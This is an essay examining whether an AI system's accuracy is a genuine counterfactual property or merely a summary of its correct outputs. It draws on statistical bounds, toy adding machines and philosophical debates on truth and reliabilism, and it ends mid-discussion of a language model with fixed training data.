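# Whether accuracy is a real property of an AI system or a summary of its correct outputs

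## Accuracy, correct outputs and the two views

Accuracy is the usual measure of how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs. A tester gives the system questions with recorded answers and reports the share of outputs that match. People then use the number more loosely, calling the system accurate or reliable and expecting it to be right about questions it has not yet been asked.

There are two ways to understand that further step. On the first view, "accurate" is a convenient word for a long list of the system's correct answers and names nothing beyond the list. On the second, accuracy is a property of the system, much as fragility is a property of a glass. The system had this property before anyone asked the first question, and it helps to explain why the answers come out right. The choice matters to anyone who relies on such a system, because a hospital, for example, buys diagnostic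 software for the answers it will give in the future.

### Correct outputs and two kinds of accuracy

Given a question x, a system outputs h(x), which is correct when it equals the true answer, c(x). In arithmetic c(x) is beyond dispute, but in most other subjects somebody has to supply it. Companies usually rely on outside labelling firms for this, as Zhang, Harman and colleagues note in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), so in practice "correct" often means that the output agrees with the label.

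Test accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a particular finite set of m questions:

test accuracy = (number of the m questions for which h(x) = c(x)) / m

Expected accuracy is the probability that an AI system gives a correct output on a question drawn from a stated distribution D. The distribution sets how likely each question is to come up.

expected accuracy = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn at random from D

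Zhang and colleagues call the same two quantities "empirical correctness" and "correctness". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a closely related pair, "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives each a separate statistical treatment. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, two language models may differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider population of similar questions, because the error bars for the wider population have to allow for luck in which questions the benchmark contains.

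Test accuracy only estimates expected accuracy, since another random sample from D would probably have given a different share of correct outputs. The estimate is fair if, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, nobody uses the test questions to choose or build the system. A developer who tries fifty candidate systems on one set of questions and reports the best one's score on that same set will tend to overstate its expected accuracy. Developers therefore split their data into a training set for building the system and a test set for measuring it, and strictly speaking the test set can be used only once.

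Many language models also pick their words partly at random, so h(x) may differ between two runs on the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounts for this by splitting each score into the system's average score on that question and a random remainder. For such a system, expected accuracy averages over both the draw of the question and the randomness in the answer.

### What 500 correct answers out of 500 establish

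Suppose a system correctly answers all 500 questions drawn independently at random from D. Its test accuracy is 100%, but how low could its expected accuracy be?

If expected accuracy is p, the probability of 500 correct answers in a row is p^500. For p = 0.999 that comes to about 61%, so a perfect score would be no surprise. For p = 0.99 it is about 0.7%. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which the probability has dropped to 5%:

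p^500 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.994

So the bound is about 99.4%, an error rate of at most 0.6%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula for small clinical studies in which no patient suffers a given side effect. With n patients, the upper limit on the rate is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* gives a rougher version for mental arithmetic, the "rule of three". If an event never occurs in n cases, its rate lies between 0 and 3/n. For 500 cases, the upper limit is 3/500, which is again 0.6%.

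The 95% describes the method, which sets the lower bound too high in at most 5% of samples, whatever the true expected accuracy is. The more familiar error bar fails at a perfect score. Its width depends on √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of correct answers, so when p̂ = 1 the width is zero, which wrongly implies that 500 answers leave no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give this as one of their reasons for not using that formula when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

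The bound also depends on the answers being independent. Some benchmarks contain the same problem in several languages, or many questions about one passage, and Miller shows that ignoring such groups can make the standard error three times too small. In the extreme case, where the answers in a group are either all correct or all incorrect, each group counts as a single observation. If the 500 questions were 50 problems in ten languages each, the bound could fall to 0.05^(1/50), about 94.2%.

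Even with perfect sampling, the bound holds only for D.

### Three adding machines

Take three machines that add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs of such numbers.

The carrying machine adds the units, carries a ten if there is one, and adds the tens, as children learn to do on paper. The full-table machine stores the answers to all 10,000 pairs and looks them up. The partial-table machine stores the answers to 8,000 pairs and prints 0 for any other pair.

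| Machine | Questions from the 8,000 pairs | Uniform questions from all 10,000 | Pairs of three-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full table | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Partial table | 100% | about 80% | 0% |

All three machines correctly answer every question drawn from the 8,000 pairs, so a longer test on those pairs would give the same result. A tester who draws 500 such questions will see 500 correct answers from each machine and can correctly report a lower bound of 99.4% for that distribution. If the questions are instead drawn uniformly, with each of the 10,000 pairs equally likely, the partial-table machine's accuracy drops to about 80%. (The figure is 80.01% if 0 + 0 is among the missing pairs, because the machine's answer of 0 is then correct.) Twenty uniform questions would reveal at least one of its errors with a probability of nearly 99%.

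The full-table machine passes any test inside the range. It fails on 345 + 278 because it has no entry for that sum, while the carrying machine can solve it by repeating its step on one more column.

Stored answers are a practical problem in AI testing. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose problems come from a popular tutorial site. The top models are those whose training data included the site. Their scores are stable and reproducible, but the inference "these models can code" is false. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its datasets out of developers' reach. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, this is meant to stop benchmark data from leaking into training and inflating scores.

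### Trained networks

Anyone can open the adding machines and see a rule or a table. Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes a rule or a table into them.

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the outputs are useless. A program then feeds in examples from the training set, measures how far each output is from the labelled answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a great many times, until the developers are satisfied. The weights then stay fixed, so every question goes through the same calculation until the developers produce a new version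 by training the network further.

The network's fixed weights determine what it would output, or with what probability, even for a question that nobody ever asks. Training does not reveal how the network gets its answers. A network trained on sums might learn something like carrying, something like a table, or a mix of the two, and it could score highly on the training pairs with any of them. Grote and colleagues mention the extreme case of a deep network trained on white noise, which fits its training sample very well but fails on new samples because there was no pattern to find.

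Interpretability research tries to find out what calculation a network has learned to perform. Researchers record the numbers that pass between layers while the network processes a question, or change some of them and see how the output changes. Grote and colleagues describe a well-known classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. It correctly identified wolves in snow, but the same method would mislabel a husky in snow. The interpretability tools also need checking, because some leading explanation techniques disagree with one another and some are wrong.

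### The summary view and the robust-property view

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a situation that did not arise. Suppose nobody asked the carrying machine for 27 + 58. The statement "If someone had asked, it would have printed 85" is then a counterfactual. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes a formula of the same form from the philosopher David Lewis: if x were to undergo a certain stimulus, x would give a certain response.

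On the summary view, calling a system accurate only generalises over its particular correct outputs, which come first. The view resembles deflationism about truth, on which the word "true" serves mainly to generalise over claims. Some AI researchers write in a similar spirit without taking up the philosophy. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and its terms for behaviour as labels for clusters of outputs under a scoring rule. This is a cautious approach, because many incompatible accounts of a system's internals fit the same outputs. But the word "can" in that definition covers more than the recorded outputs, so a strict summary view would have to do without it.

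On the robust-property view, accuracy is a property of the system that holds across counterfactual situations and helps to explain its correct outputs. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They describe a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and contrast it with accuracy scores tied to one mix of benchmark questions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly separates competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it), so a system may fail on one occasion and still have the competence.

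Testers who think this way often borrow a model from educational testing called item response theory. In a common version the probability of a correct answer is

Pr(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a how sharply the question separates able systems from less able ones, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that most AI evaluations use a simpler theory, on which capability just is average performance over the distribution of questions. The two theories can disagree. Under item response theory, two systems with the same share of correct answers may receive different abilities if they miss different questions.

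Estimating θ, the ability parameter in item response theory, does not show that ability is a real property of a system. The carrying machine and the full-table machine give identical outputs on all 10,000 pairs, so any method that computes θ from those outputs must assign them the same ability, even though only one of them carries. In its chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab adopts a stricter standard from the psychologist Denny Borsboom: a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The lab adds that scores alone cannot show this, because different hidden structures can generate the same data. People who hold the summary view can therefore use item response theory to make forecasts without believing that θ is a real property.

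### Extension, basis and explanation

Much of the argument between the views goes wrong because people treat three questions as one.

The question of extension is whether the system would also be right in cases that nobody has tried. The 99.4% bound bears on this question within D. So does the comparison between the machines. The full-table machine is accurate for every pair in the range, including pairs that no user will ever enter, but not beyond it.

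A system can be accurate over a wide range without its correct outputs sharing a single basis, meaning the underlying structure that produces them, which in a network is its weights and computations. All of the carrying machine's correct answers depend on one procedure. Disconnecting the carry makes 6,975 of the 10,000 answers wrong, and only the 3,025 pairs in which no column reaches ten are still added correctly. The full-table machine has no such shared procedure, so someone could erase its entry for 27 + 58 without changing the other 9,999 answers. A shared procedure also does not guarantee accuracy, since the machine with the disconnected carry still follows a single rule and is wrong most of the time.

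The remaining question is whether accuracy explains anything. The full-table machine printed 85 for 27 + 58 because the entry for that pair contains 85. Its success on other pairs adds nothing to that explanation. The carrying machine printed 85 because it added 7 and 8, carried the ten, and added the tens. This explanation does cover other pairs, but it refers to a procedure and not to accuracy. Someone could accept that the machine would be right about every sum and that one procedure is responsible, and still doubt that its accuracy, as opposed to its carrying, explains any of its answers.

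## The case for accuracy as a summary of instances

People with true beliefs tend to get what they want. Some philosophers think truth is a property that helps to explain this success. Others think the word "true" only sums up many separate cases in which someone believed that something was so, and it was. The summary view of accuracy can borrow its best arguments from the second group. This report applies the debate to AI systems, which none of these philosophers discusses.

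### Truth and successful action

Deflationists hold that truth has no deeper nature. They start from a schema:

The claim that p is true if and only if p.

Deflationists hold that the claim that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white, and that little more needs saying about its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997, revised June 2026) compares being true with being a game. Chess and catch are both games, but no common explanation covers why each is one, whereas all mammals are mammals because of shared descent. Similarly, Venezuela's political history explains why it is true that Caracas is the capital, and physics explains why it is true that the Earth goes round the Sun, but the two truths have no explanation in common.

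The word "true" is still useful because someone who trusts Smith completely can't list everything Smith might say, but can say that everything Smith says is true.

The summary view treats accuracy the same way. The carrying machine's answer to 27 + 58 is correct because the sum is 85, and a diagnostic program's output "pneumonia" is correct because the patient has pneumonia. "Accurate" lets a speaker cover all such cases without listing them.

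Hilary Putnam gave the standard objection to deflationism, now called the success argument. He argued that people tend to reach their goals if their beliefs about how to reach them are true, and that many of those beliefs are true, so people tend to reach their goals. He said something similar about the success of science, which is the source of the no-miracles argument. The first premise seems to hold even for beliefs nobody has ever had, so it looks like a law of nature. Because metal objects conduct electricity, we conclude that being metal helps explain why a wire conducts. By the same reasoning, if true beliefs lead to success, we should conclude that being true helps explain why people succeed.

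A driver may reach the hospital because the navigation system's output was correct. This explanation is close to Putnam's argument, with an output in place of a belief. But people also use accuracy to explain the correctness itself, saying that the output was correct because the system is accurate. The summary view and the robust-property view disagree about this second explanation, and arguments about truth apply only partly to it.

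### Horwich's reply

The deflationist Paul Horwich answers the success argument with a single case. Bill wants a beer and gets one by nodding to the bartender. Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, spells out the explanation in more detail than Horwich does. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. Bill wants a beer.
2. Bill believes that nodding will get him a beer.
3. Other things being equal, a rational agent who wants something and believes that an action will bring it about performs that action.
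4. Bill is rational, so he nods.
5. Nodding will get Bill a beer.
6. So Bill gets a beer, which is what he wanted.

The list explains Bill's success without using the word "true". To call his belief true is just to say that he believes nodding will get him a beer and that it will, and the list already contains both. His psychology explains why he nodded, and facts about the bar explain why nodding worked. According to Horwich, "true beliefs lead to success" merely generalises over explanations of this kind.

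The reply is harder to extend to beliefs that are not about how to get something. Engineers rely on the theory that nothing travels faster than light, which does not tell anyone what to do. Horwich answers that people infer practical beliefs from such theories, and that these beliefs are more likely to be true if they come from true premises. Wrenn, in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, points out that this could mean more likely to be true than false, or more likely to be true than beliefs inferred from false premises. Horwich needs the second reading but does not argue for it. The right false belief can sometimes serve better than a true one. Similarly, the wolf classifier that relied on snow got some labels right by using a bad general rule.

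For a single output, though, Horwich's pattern fits an AI system well. When the carrying machine prints 85 for 27 + 58, its procedure explains the output, arithmetic explains why the output is correct, and accuracy adds nothing to the explanation. A neural network's calculation is far longer, but the same argument applies. If a researcher could follow every step from a chest scan to the output "pneumonia", and a doctor could explain why the patient has pneumonia, together they would have explained the correct output.

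### Explaining each case and explaining the pattern

Anil Gupta objects that explaining every instance of a generalisation may not explain the generalisation. Suppose everyone on a boat died. Jack had a heart attack, Mohini drowned, and so on. Someone who knows how each passenger died may still not know why everyone died. Perhaps the boat capsized, or perhaps there was no overall reason and separate misfortunes happened to strike everyone on board.

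Wrenn similarly argues that we could explain why each member of a population is male or female without explaining why the population has that ratio of males to females. Accuracy is also a ratio. Suppose a network answers 940 of 1,000 medical questions correctly. A complete record of its calculations would show how it produced each answer, but a hospital could still reasonably ask why the score was 94% and not 60%. A useful answer might be that the training data covered every common disease and that most of the errors concerned rare ones.

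The philosopher Darren Bradley, who defends deflationism on this point, replies that the instances do sometimes explain the generalisation. If the only people on a boat were Jack, who had a fatal heart attack, and Mohini, who drowned, then those two deaths explain why everyone on it died. Gupta also objects that a list of actual successes leaves out what would happen in other situations. Bradley answers by adding possible actions to the list. He compares deflationism with the Humean view of laws of nature, on which the laws hold because of particular events.

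The adding machines suggest that both men are partly right. Suppose the maker of a full-table machine filled in all 10,000 entries at random and, by luck, got every one right. Nothing beyond the list of entries would explain its correct answers. The maker of an ordinary full-table machine works out each sum before storing it, so its correct answers have a common explanation, but one that lies outside the machine. In the carrying machine, the common explanation is the procedure inside. All three machines are 100% accurate within the range. Gupta's objection gives us a reason to look for a common explanation, but the explanations we find are a careful maker and a procedure for carrying, and neither of these is accuracy.

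Philip Kitcher develops the objection with an example about a map, which Wrenn discusses. In the example, Ophelia has memorised a good map of Elsinore. She finds her way to the brook, the chapel, the cliffs and the graveyard, and would also find places she has never visited. Kitcher calls for an explanation of this systematic success, rather than the success of one trip.

When Ophelia wants to reach the chapel, she takes the route her map leads her to take, and on trip after trip that route does go to the chapel. Kitcher thinks deflationists cannot explain why. For them, "the map is accurate" means only that the chapel is where she thinks it is, the brook is where she thinks it is, and so on. He thinks the explanation is a real causal relation between her map and the town that makes her beliefs correspond to the facts.

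Wrenn agrees that explanations of single trips give no reason to expect the next trip to succeed, but he denies that correspondence helps. Suppose two Ophelias are alike in every internal respect, but one is in Elsinore as mapped and the other is in a town with a different layout. They turn left and right at the same moments, and only one of them arrives. So the map's accuracy makes no difference to what the map causes Ophelia to do. Her success depends on the map's effects on her behaviour together with the layout of the town. Wrenn leaves the rest of the puzzle to the philosophy of mind. Perhaps part of being a belief is leading to actions that would work if the belief were true, or perhaps natural selection favoured creatures whose decisions worked.

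The same comparison applies to software. Suppose two copies of a navigation network, with identical weights, run in two towns that have the same street names but different layouts. Given the same request, the copies give the same directions, which are right in one town and wrong in the other. This is a problem for the view that accuracy lies wholly inside the system, but a defender of the robust-property view can avoid it by treating accuracy as a relation between the system and a set of situations. Training explains why the directions are right so often in the town whose streets the network learned, as natural selection does in Wrenn's account, and the summary view can describe each of training's corrections to the weights individually.

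Kitcher still has a point, because one map serves all of Ophelia's trips and a list of the successful ones leaves it out. A sensible defender of the summary view has to admit that an AI system may contain a similar structure, but can still deny that "accuracy" refers to it.

### Lucky success

Gamester argues that Horwich's explanations cannot distinguish lucky success from success that is no accident. His example is a very easy game show. A host puts a cheque for a million pounds in box X, next to an empty box Y, and the contestant has to choose the box with the cheque.

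- Alison chooses box X and wins the money.
- Bryan also chooses box X, but someone has secretly moved the cheque to box Y, so he wins nothing.
- Callum is in Bryan's position and chooses box X too. A billionaire in the audience loves box X, and she is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds.

Unlike Alison's success, Callum's is a coincidence, and for Gamester this is a difference in how we can explain them. If it is a coincidence that the Sun and the Moon look about the same size from Earth, the best we can do is explain each one's apparent size separately. If two people look alike because they are sisters, explaining each face separately would leave out the reason for the resemblance.

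Horwich's steps apply to both winners. Each wanted a million pounds, believed that choosing box X would bring it, and chose box X, which did bring it. If those steps were the whole explanation in both cases, Alison's success would be as much a coincidence as Callum's. Gamester concludes that the steps leave something out, which he thinks is truth, because Alison was right about where the cheque was and Callum was wrong.

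A deflationist could add to the story that Alison believed the cheque was in box X, and that it was there. Gamester replies that this match between belief and fact is what deflationists say explains nothing. He also considers whether truth and success might occur together only because a third factor causes both. For example, cars with more safety equipment might have fewer fatal crashes because careful drivers buy them, even if the equipment does nothing. But Alison and Callum could be psychologically identical up to the moment of choosing, so nothing in their minds can explain why only one of them was lucky.

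An adding machine can also be right by luck. The partial-table machine prints 0 for every pair missing from its table, so if 0 + 0 is missing, its answer to that sum is correct by chance. If 27 + 58 is in the table, its answer comes from an entry that contains the correct sum. On Horwich's pattern the two cases look the same, because each time the machine printed a number and the number was the sum, and each adds one correct output to the score. Similarly, a language model that falls back on option A for multiple-choice questions it can't otherwise answer will get about a quarter of them right if the correct options are evenly spread over four letters.

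So a count of correct outputs mixes lucky answers with the rest. But Gamester's remedy does not work here, because both of the machine's outputs are correct. They differ in how the machine produced them, since it would have printed 0 for any other missing pair, while the stored 85 is there because someone worked out that sum. The argument from luck therefore gives us a reason to examine how correct outputs are produced, but no reason yet to add accuracy as a further cause.

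De Rizzo (2025), in *Deflationism, explanation and "because"*, comes to a similar conclusion about the game show. He changes Callum's story so that the cheque really is in box X, as Callum believes, but the million pounds he receives still comes from the billionaire. We can even add that the show put the cheque there by mistake and that Callum's choice would have earned him nothing without the billionaire. His belief about the cheque's location is now as true as Alison's, but his success is still a coincidence, so truth cannot be what distinguishes his case from Alison's. According to De Rizzo, the difference is that an unexpected cause, the billionaire, comes between Callum's choice and the money, and a deflationist is free to mention her.

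Gamester has a possible reply. If the show would not have paid, Callum was wrong to believe that choosing the box with the cheque would make him rich, so one of the beliefs behind his choice is still false. If the show would have paid, he was going to get the money anyway, and his success is less clearly a coincidence. This reply does not work for the adding machine, because it prints a correct answer to 0 + 0 and is still lucky.

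### A general law without a property of truth

If Jack fetched water because he correctly believed there was water in the bucket, we expect that a correct belief about water in a bottle would also have led him to succeed. Michael Lynch objects that Horwich's explanation doesn't support this expectation because it mentions only the bucket. Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, concedes that Horwich's approach is too weak here. He compares it to replacing F = ma with a rule about balls of one particular mass under one particular force. That rule gives the right acceleration but doesn't show that balls of other masses accelerate for the same reason.

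Wrenn's own solution starts from an ambiguity in the word "belief", which can mean what someone believes or the state of believing it. Deflationists deny that the truth of a proposition explains anything beyond what the facts explain. They can still allow that being in a state with a true content explains success, provided they can state the law behind it without relying on truth as a substantial property. He derives that law as follows:

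1. For any person and any p, a belief that p disposes the person to act as if p. This is part of what makes a state a belief.
2. To act as if p is to do things that would ordinarily succeed if p.
3. So, for any person and any p, if the person acts on a belief that p, and p, then the action ordinarily succeeds.

The conclusion is the law that true beliefs promote success, stated without the word "true". We normally say "true beliefs" because everyday English has no easy way to say "for any p" when p stands for a whole sentence. The law covers Jack's bottle as well as his bucket, which answers Lynch. It also covers each of the many beliefs that make up Ophelia's map. Alison's success in Gamester's contest is an instance of the law, but Callum's is not, because no similar law connects false beliefs with success.

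The definition in step 2 builds the link with success into "acting as if p", so a critic may wonder how much the law explains. Wrenn also admits that philosophers disagree about how to understand "for any p". De Rizzo objects that believing a nod will bring a beer and believing a box will bring a million pounds have nothing substantial in common except that both are beliefs. "True" at least seems to pick out a feature shared by beliefs that lead to success, and the deflationary version loses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that it is not clear that deflationists can't use a law of this kind.

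Wrenn's law applies unchanged to the driver with the navigation system. She comes to believe that the road on the left leads to the hospital and acts on that belief, and the road does lead there. This explains why correct outputs are useful, but not why the system gives them, because an output need not be correct, and a badly trained network also produces outputs.

To explain the correct outputs in Wrenn's style, we would need a general law about the system itself. We have one for the carrying machine, because we can prove from its procedure that it prints a + b for any a and b from 0 to 99. The law covers pairs that nobody will ever enter, and it does not contain the word "accurate". A defender of the summary view can then say that "accurate" generalises over the outputs a system would give as well as those it has given. This version is much closer to the robust-property view than the strict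 version, which covers only the outputs a system has given. The remaining dispute is whether accuracy explains anything that the procedure does not. For most trained networks nobody can yet give a proof like this, so claims about untried questions rest largely on tests.

### Averages

Bradley thinks "true" could help explain things even if it only abbreviates a long list, though deflationists and their critics mostly agree that it couldn't. He compares it to an average. Suppose the galaxy has an average of 2.4 planets per star. That is short for an endless list of alternatives, such as 12 planets and 5 stars, or 24 planets and 10 stars. Yet scientists often use averages in explanations. The average number of planets per star helps to explain how likely life is elsewhere. A rise in average temperature explains why the polar ice caps have shrunk, and the average fitness of long-beaked finches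 explains why they became more common.

On Bradley's account, truth works the same way. "Bob had a true belief about where the beer was" is short for another endless list: the beer was in the fridge and Bob believed it was in the fridge, or it was in the cupboard and he believed it was in the cupboard, and so on. The list can explain why Bob got his beer even if its items have no deeper nature in common.

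An explanation that mentions Bob's true belief can be better than one that says only that the beer was in the fridge. Bradley borrows an example from Putnam, who asked why a square peg won't go through a round hole. The good explanation is about the shapes and the rigidity of the materials, and a full account of the atoms would obscure it. If the beer had been in the cupboard and Bob had known that, he would still have got his beer. Unlike the explanation about the fridge, the one that mentions his true belief would still hold.

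This argument applies directly to accuracy, because accuracy is an average. If each output scores 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is not, test accuracy is the plain mean of the scores, and expected accuracy is a mean weighted by how likely each question is to come up. Like the average number of planets, both figures leave out a great deal. "80% accurate" describes every way a machine can be right about exactly 8,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and the number of those ways has more than 2,000 digits.

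Suppose an office uses the partial-table machine for 1,000 sums a day, drawn independently and uniformly from the 10,000 pairs. On about 95% of days it will get between 175 and 225 wrong answers. The number is around 200 rather than around 20 because the machine is 80% accurate. A list of the 2,000 missing pairs would not explain this any better, since a machine with 2,000 different gaps would make about as many mistakes. If Bradley is right, accuracy explains the office's error rate even though it is only a summary and the correct outputs need have no unified basis. Supporters of the summary view could then accept that accuracy sometimes explains things, although stricter supporters would deny it.

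It does not follow that accuracy explains any single correct answer. An average of 2.4 planets per star doesn't explain why the Sun has eight. Similarly, the machine's 80% accuracy doesn't explain its answer to 27 + 58; a stored entry does. That answer is also one of the answers averaged, so explaining it by the average would, in small part, be explaining it by itself. If accuracy is a disposition rather than an average, it might explain single answers better.

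Even for the error rate, this explanation holds only while the office draws its sums from the whole range. If all the sums came from the stored pairs, the machine would make no mistakes, and the 80% would not explain why.

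## Accuracy across counterfactual situations

The office with the partial-table machine cares about tomorrow's sums, which aren't in any record of past outputs. Perhaps "accurate" describes what the machine would do with whatever sums come up, rather than its record. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long argued over a similar choice, and several of their ideas also apply to AI systems.

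### Track records and propensities

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight or careful reasoning. Alvin Goldman, who developed it, called a process reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. Comesaña (2009) distinguishes two ways to make this precise. Reliability could mean the process's track record, which depends only on the beliefs it actually produces, or its propensity, which also depends on the beliefs it would produce in cases that never arise.

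The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a man born blind who gains perfect eyesight through surgery. He wakes up, mistakes a stuffed cat for a real one and, being terrified of cats, dies of a heart attack. His new eyesight produced only one belief, which was false, so its track record is 0%, even though it would have given him mostly true beliefs had he lived.

Goldman thought ordinary ideas about justification were too vague to decide between the two readings. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, can't see how anyone could doubt that reliability is a propensity. A thermometer that has never been used may be perfectly reliable, and so may an atlas that nobody ever opens, just as a rubber band is elastic even if nobody stretches it. Counting successes is the most direct way to find out how reliable something is, but the count is only evidence of its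 reliability.

Expected accuracy is a propensity in this sense. The partial-table machine was already 80% accurate for uniform questions before the office switched it on. On the strict summary view, a machine with no outputs has no accuracy, so a buyer who asks how accurate it is would be asking about something that doesn't exist, which is hard to believe. The looser summary view avoids this problem by also covering the outputs a system would give, but it has to specify which hypothetical cases count.

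Alston requires the cases to be numerous, and varied enough to rule out other explanations of the results. A test of arithmetic, for example, needs both easy and hard sums. The cases must also be ones we typically meet, so a thermometer's wrong reading on the Sun would not count against it. He admits that this last requirement is imprecise, and that new technology can change what is typical.

Other philosophers define reliability using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. They count a process as reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs in our world and in the worlds close to it. Baumann (2009), in *Reliabilism*, asks what makes a world close. He imagines one world where the laws of nature are very different but he lives normally, and another where the laws are the same as ours but he spends some of his time as a brain in a vat. A physicist and an epistemologist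 would disagree about which is closer to our world, and his eyesight may count as reliable on one ranking and unreliable on the other. Baumann doubts that any fact settles which ranking is correct.

He prefers to define reliability by probabilities. A process P is reliable if

Pr(true belief, given P) > s, and

Pr(true belief, given P) > Pr(true belief, given no P)

where s is a suitably high threshold. The second condition is useful for AI. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that prints "healthy" for everyone is 99% accurate. But a doctor who assumed that everyone was healthy would do equally well without it, so the program fails the second condition. Probabilities also depend on which cases we count, and Baumann accepts that whether a process is reliable may vary with the context.

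### Sensitivity, adherence and safety

These definitions average over many cases. Someone who relies on a particular output may want to know whether that output is connected with the fact or merely happens to match it. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, offers two conditions for beliefs, and Kaminash, in *When Sensitivity Conflicts with Closure*, gives the refined version, which holds the method fixed. Applied to a system that correctly asserts p, they become:

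- **Sensitivity:** if p were false and the system answered by the same method, it would not assert p.
- **Adherence:** if p were true and the system answered by the same method, it would assert p.

For Nozick, a true belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. Adherence may look trivial, since p is true and the system does assert it, but the condition also covers slightly different situations in which p is still true. Later philosophers proposed a third condition:

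- **Safety:** in all similar situations where the system asserts p by the same method, p is true.

Sensitivity and safety concern different situations. Sensitivity concerns the nearest situations in which p is false, however much they differ from the actual one. Safety concerns only similar situations in which the system asserts p. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives the example of someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it will reach the basement. She would still believe this if the bag were going to snag on the way, so her belief is not sensitive. Her belief is safe, though, if the bag could not easily have snagged.

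Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. The clock shows 8:14, and somebody happens to look at it at 8:14. If the time had been 8:15, the clock would still have shown 8:14, so the reading is not sensitive. It is also not safe, because the clock gives the same reading in a very similar situation, at 8:15, and is wrong. It does meet the adherence condition, as long as the clock could not easily have stopped at some other time. A working clock's reading meets all three conditions.

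Nozick illustrates adherence with a case from Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed, and the newspapers report it in their first editions. Later all the media falsely deny it, and everyone who hears the denials believes them or no longer knows what to think. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. His belief is sensitive, but it fails adherence because he could easily have heard the denials and stopped believing that the dictator had been killed.

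### Sums and other necessary truths

Now suppose that p is "27 + 58 = 85". Sensitivity concerns what the machine would print if p were false, but p can't be false. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any statement about what would happen in an impossible situation counts as true. So, as Blome-Tillmann points out, all beliefs in necessary truths are sensitive by default. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, argue that safety becomes trivial in the same way, because an output that can't be false is not false in any similar situation. Even if a broken machine prints random digits and happens to print 85, its output is both sensitive and safe.

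Adherence rules out the broken machine, which would probably print something else on a second try. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question, and this condition also rules out the broken machine. But neither condition rules out the partial-table machine's lucky answer when 0 + 0 is missing from its table, because the machine will give that answer every time.

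To detect this kind of luck, we have to vary the question, because the facts of arithmetic can't change. If someone asks for 27 + 59 instead of 27 + 58, the carrying machine prints 86 instead of 85. Its output changes with the correct answer, and truth-tracking can't mean more than that when the facts are fixed. The partial-table machine's fallback doesn't track sums, because it gives the wrong answer for all the other pairs missing from the table.

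| Output | Sensitivity | Adherence | Safety | Correct on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock shows 8:14 at 8:14 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Random digits give 85 for 27 + 58 | Trivially | No | Trivially | No |
| Partial table gives 0 for a missing 0 + 0 | Trivially | Yes | Trivially | Not by the same fallback |
| Partial table gives a stored 85 for 27 + 58 | Trivially | Yes | Trivially | Depends on the gaps |
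| Full table gives 85 for 27 + 58 | Trivially | Yes | Trivially | Yes |
| Carrying machine gives 85 for 27 + 58 | Trivially | Yes | Trivially | Yes |

When the machine looks up 85 as the stored answer to 27 + 58, its accuracy on nearby questions depends on where the gaps in the table are. Suppose the 2,000 missing pairs are exactly those whose first number is 80 or more. Then every question close to 27 + 58 is in the table. If the gaps are scattered at random instead, there is only about a 41% chance that the table contains all four questions one step away (26 + 58, 28 + 58, 27 + 57 and 27 + 59). The machine's expected accuracy on uniform questions is about 80% in both cases. So by varying the question, the user can learn how far the machine stays right around a particular question, which the average doesn't show.

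A defender of the robust-property view can use truth-tracking to show that accuracy extends to untried cases, but not that one procedure is responsible. Within its range, a machine that looks up sums in a full table tracks them just as well as one that adds by carrying.

The repair also requires us to say what counts as the same method, which is usually harder for a neural network than for an adding machine. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that one prominent version of safety, tied to the basis of a belief, still has trouble with necessary truths.

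### The fixed language model

Unlike the answer to a sum, a country's capital can change. Suppose a language model has training data up to the end of 2025 and no access to search. It correctly answers "Caracas" when asked for the capital of Venezuela. Would it have answered differently if the capital had been somewhere else?

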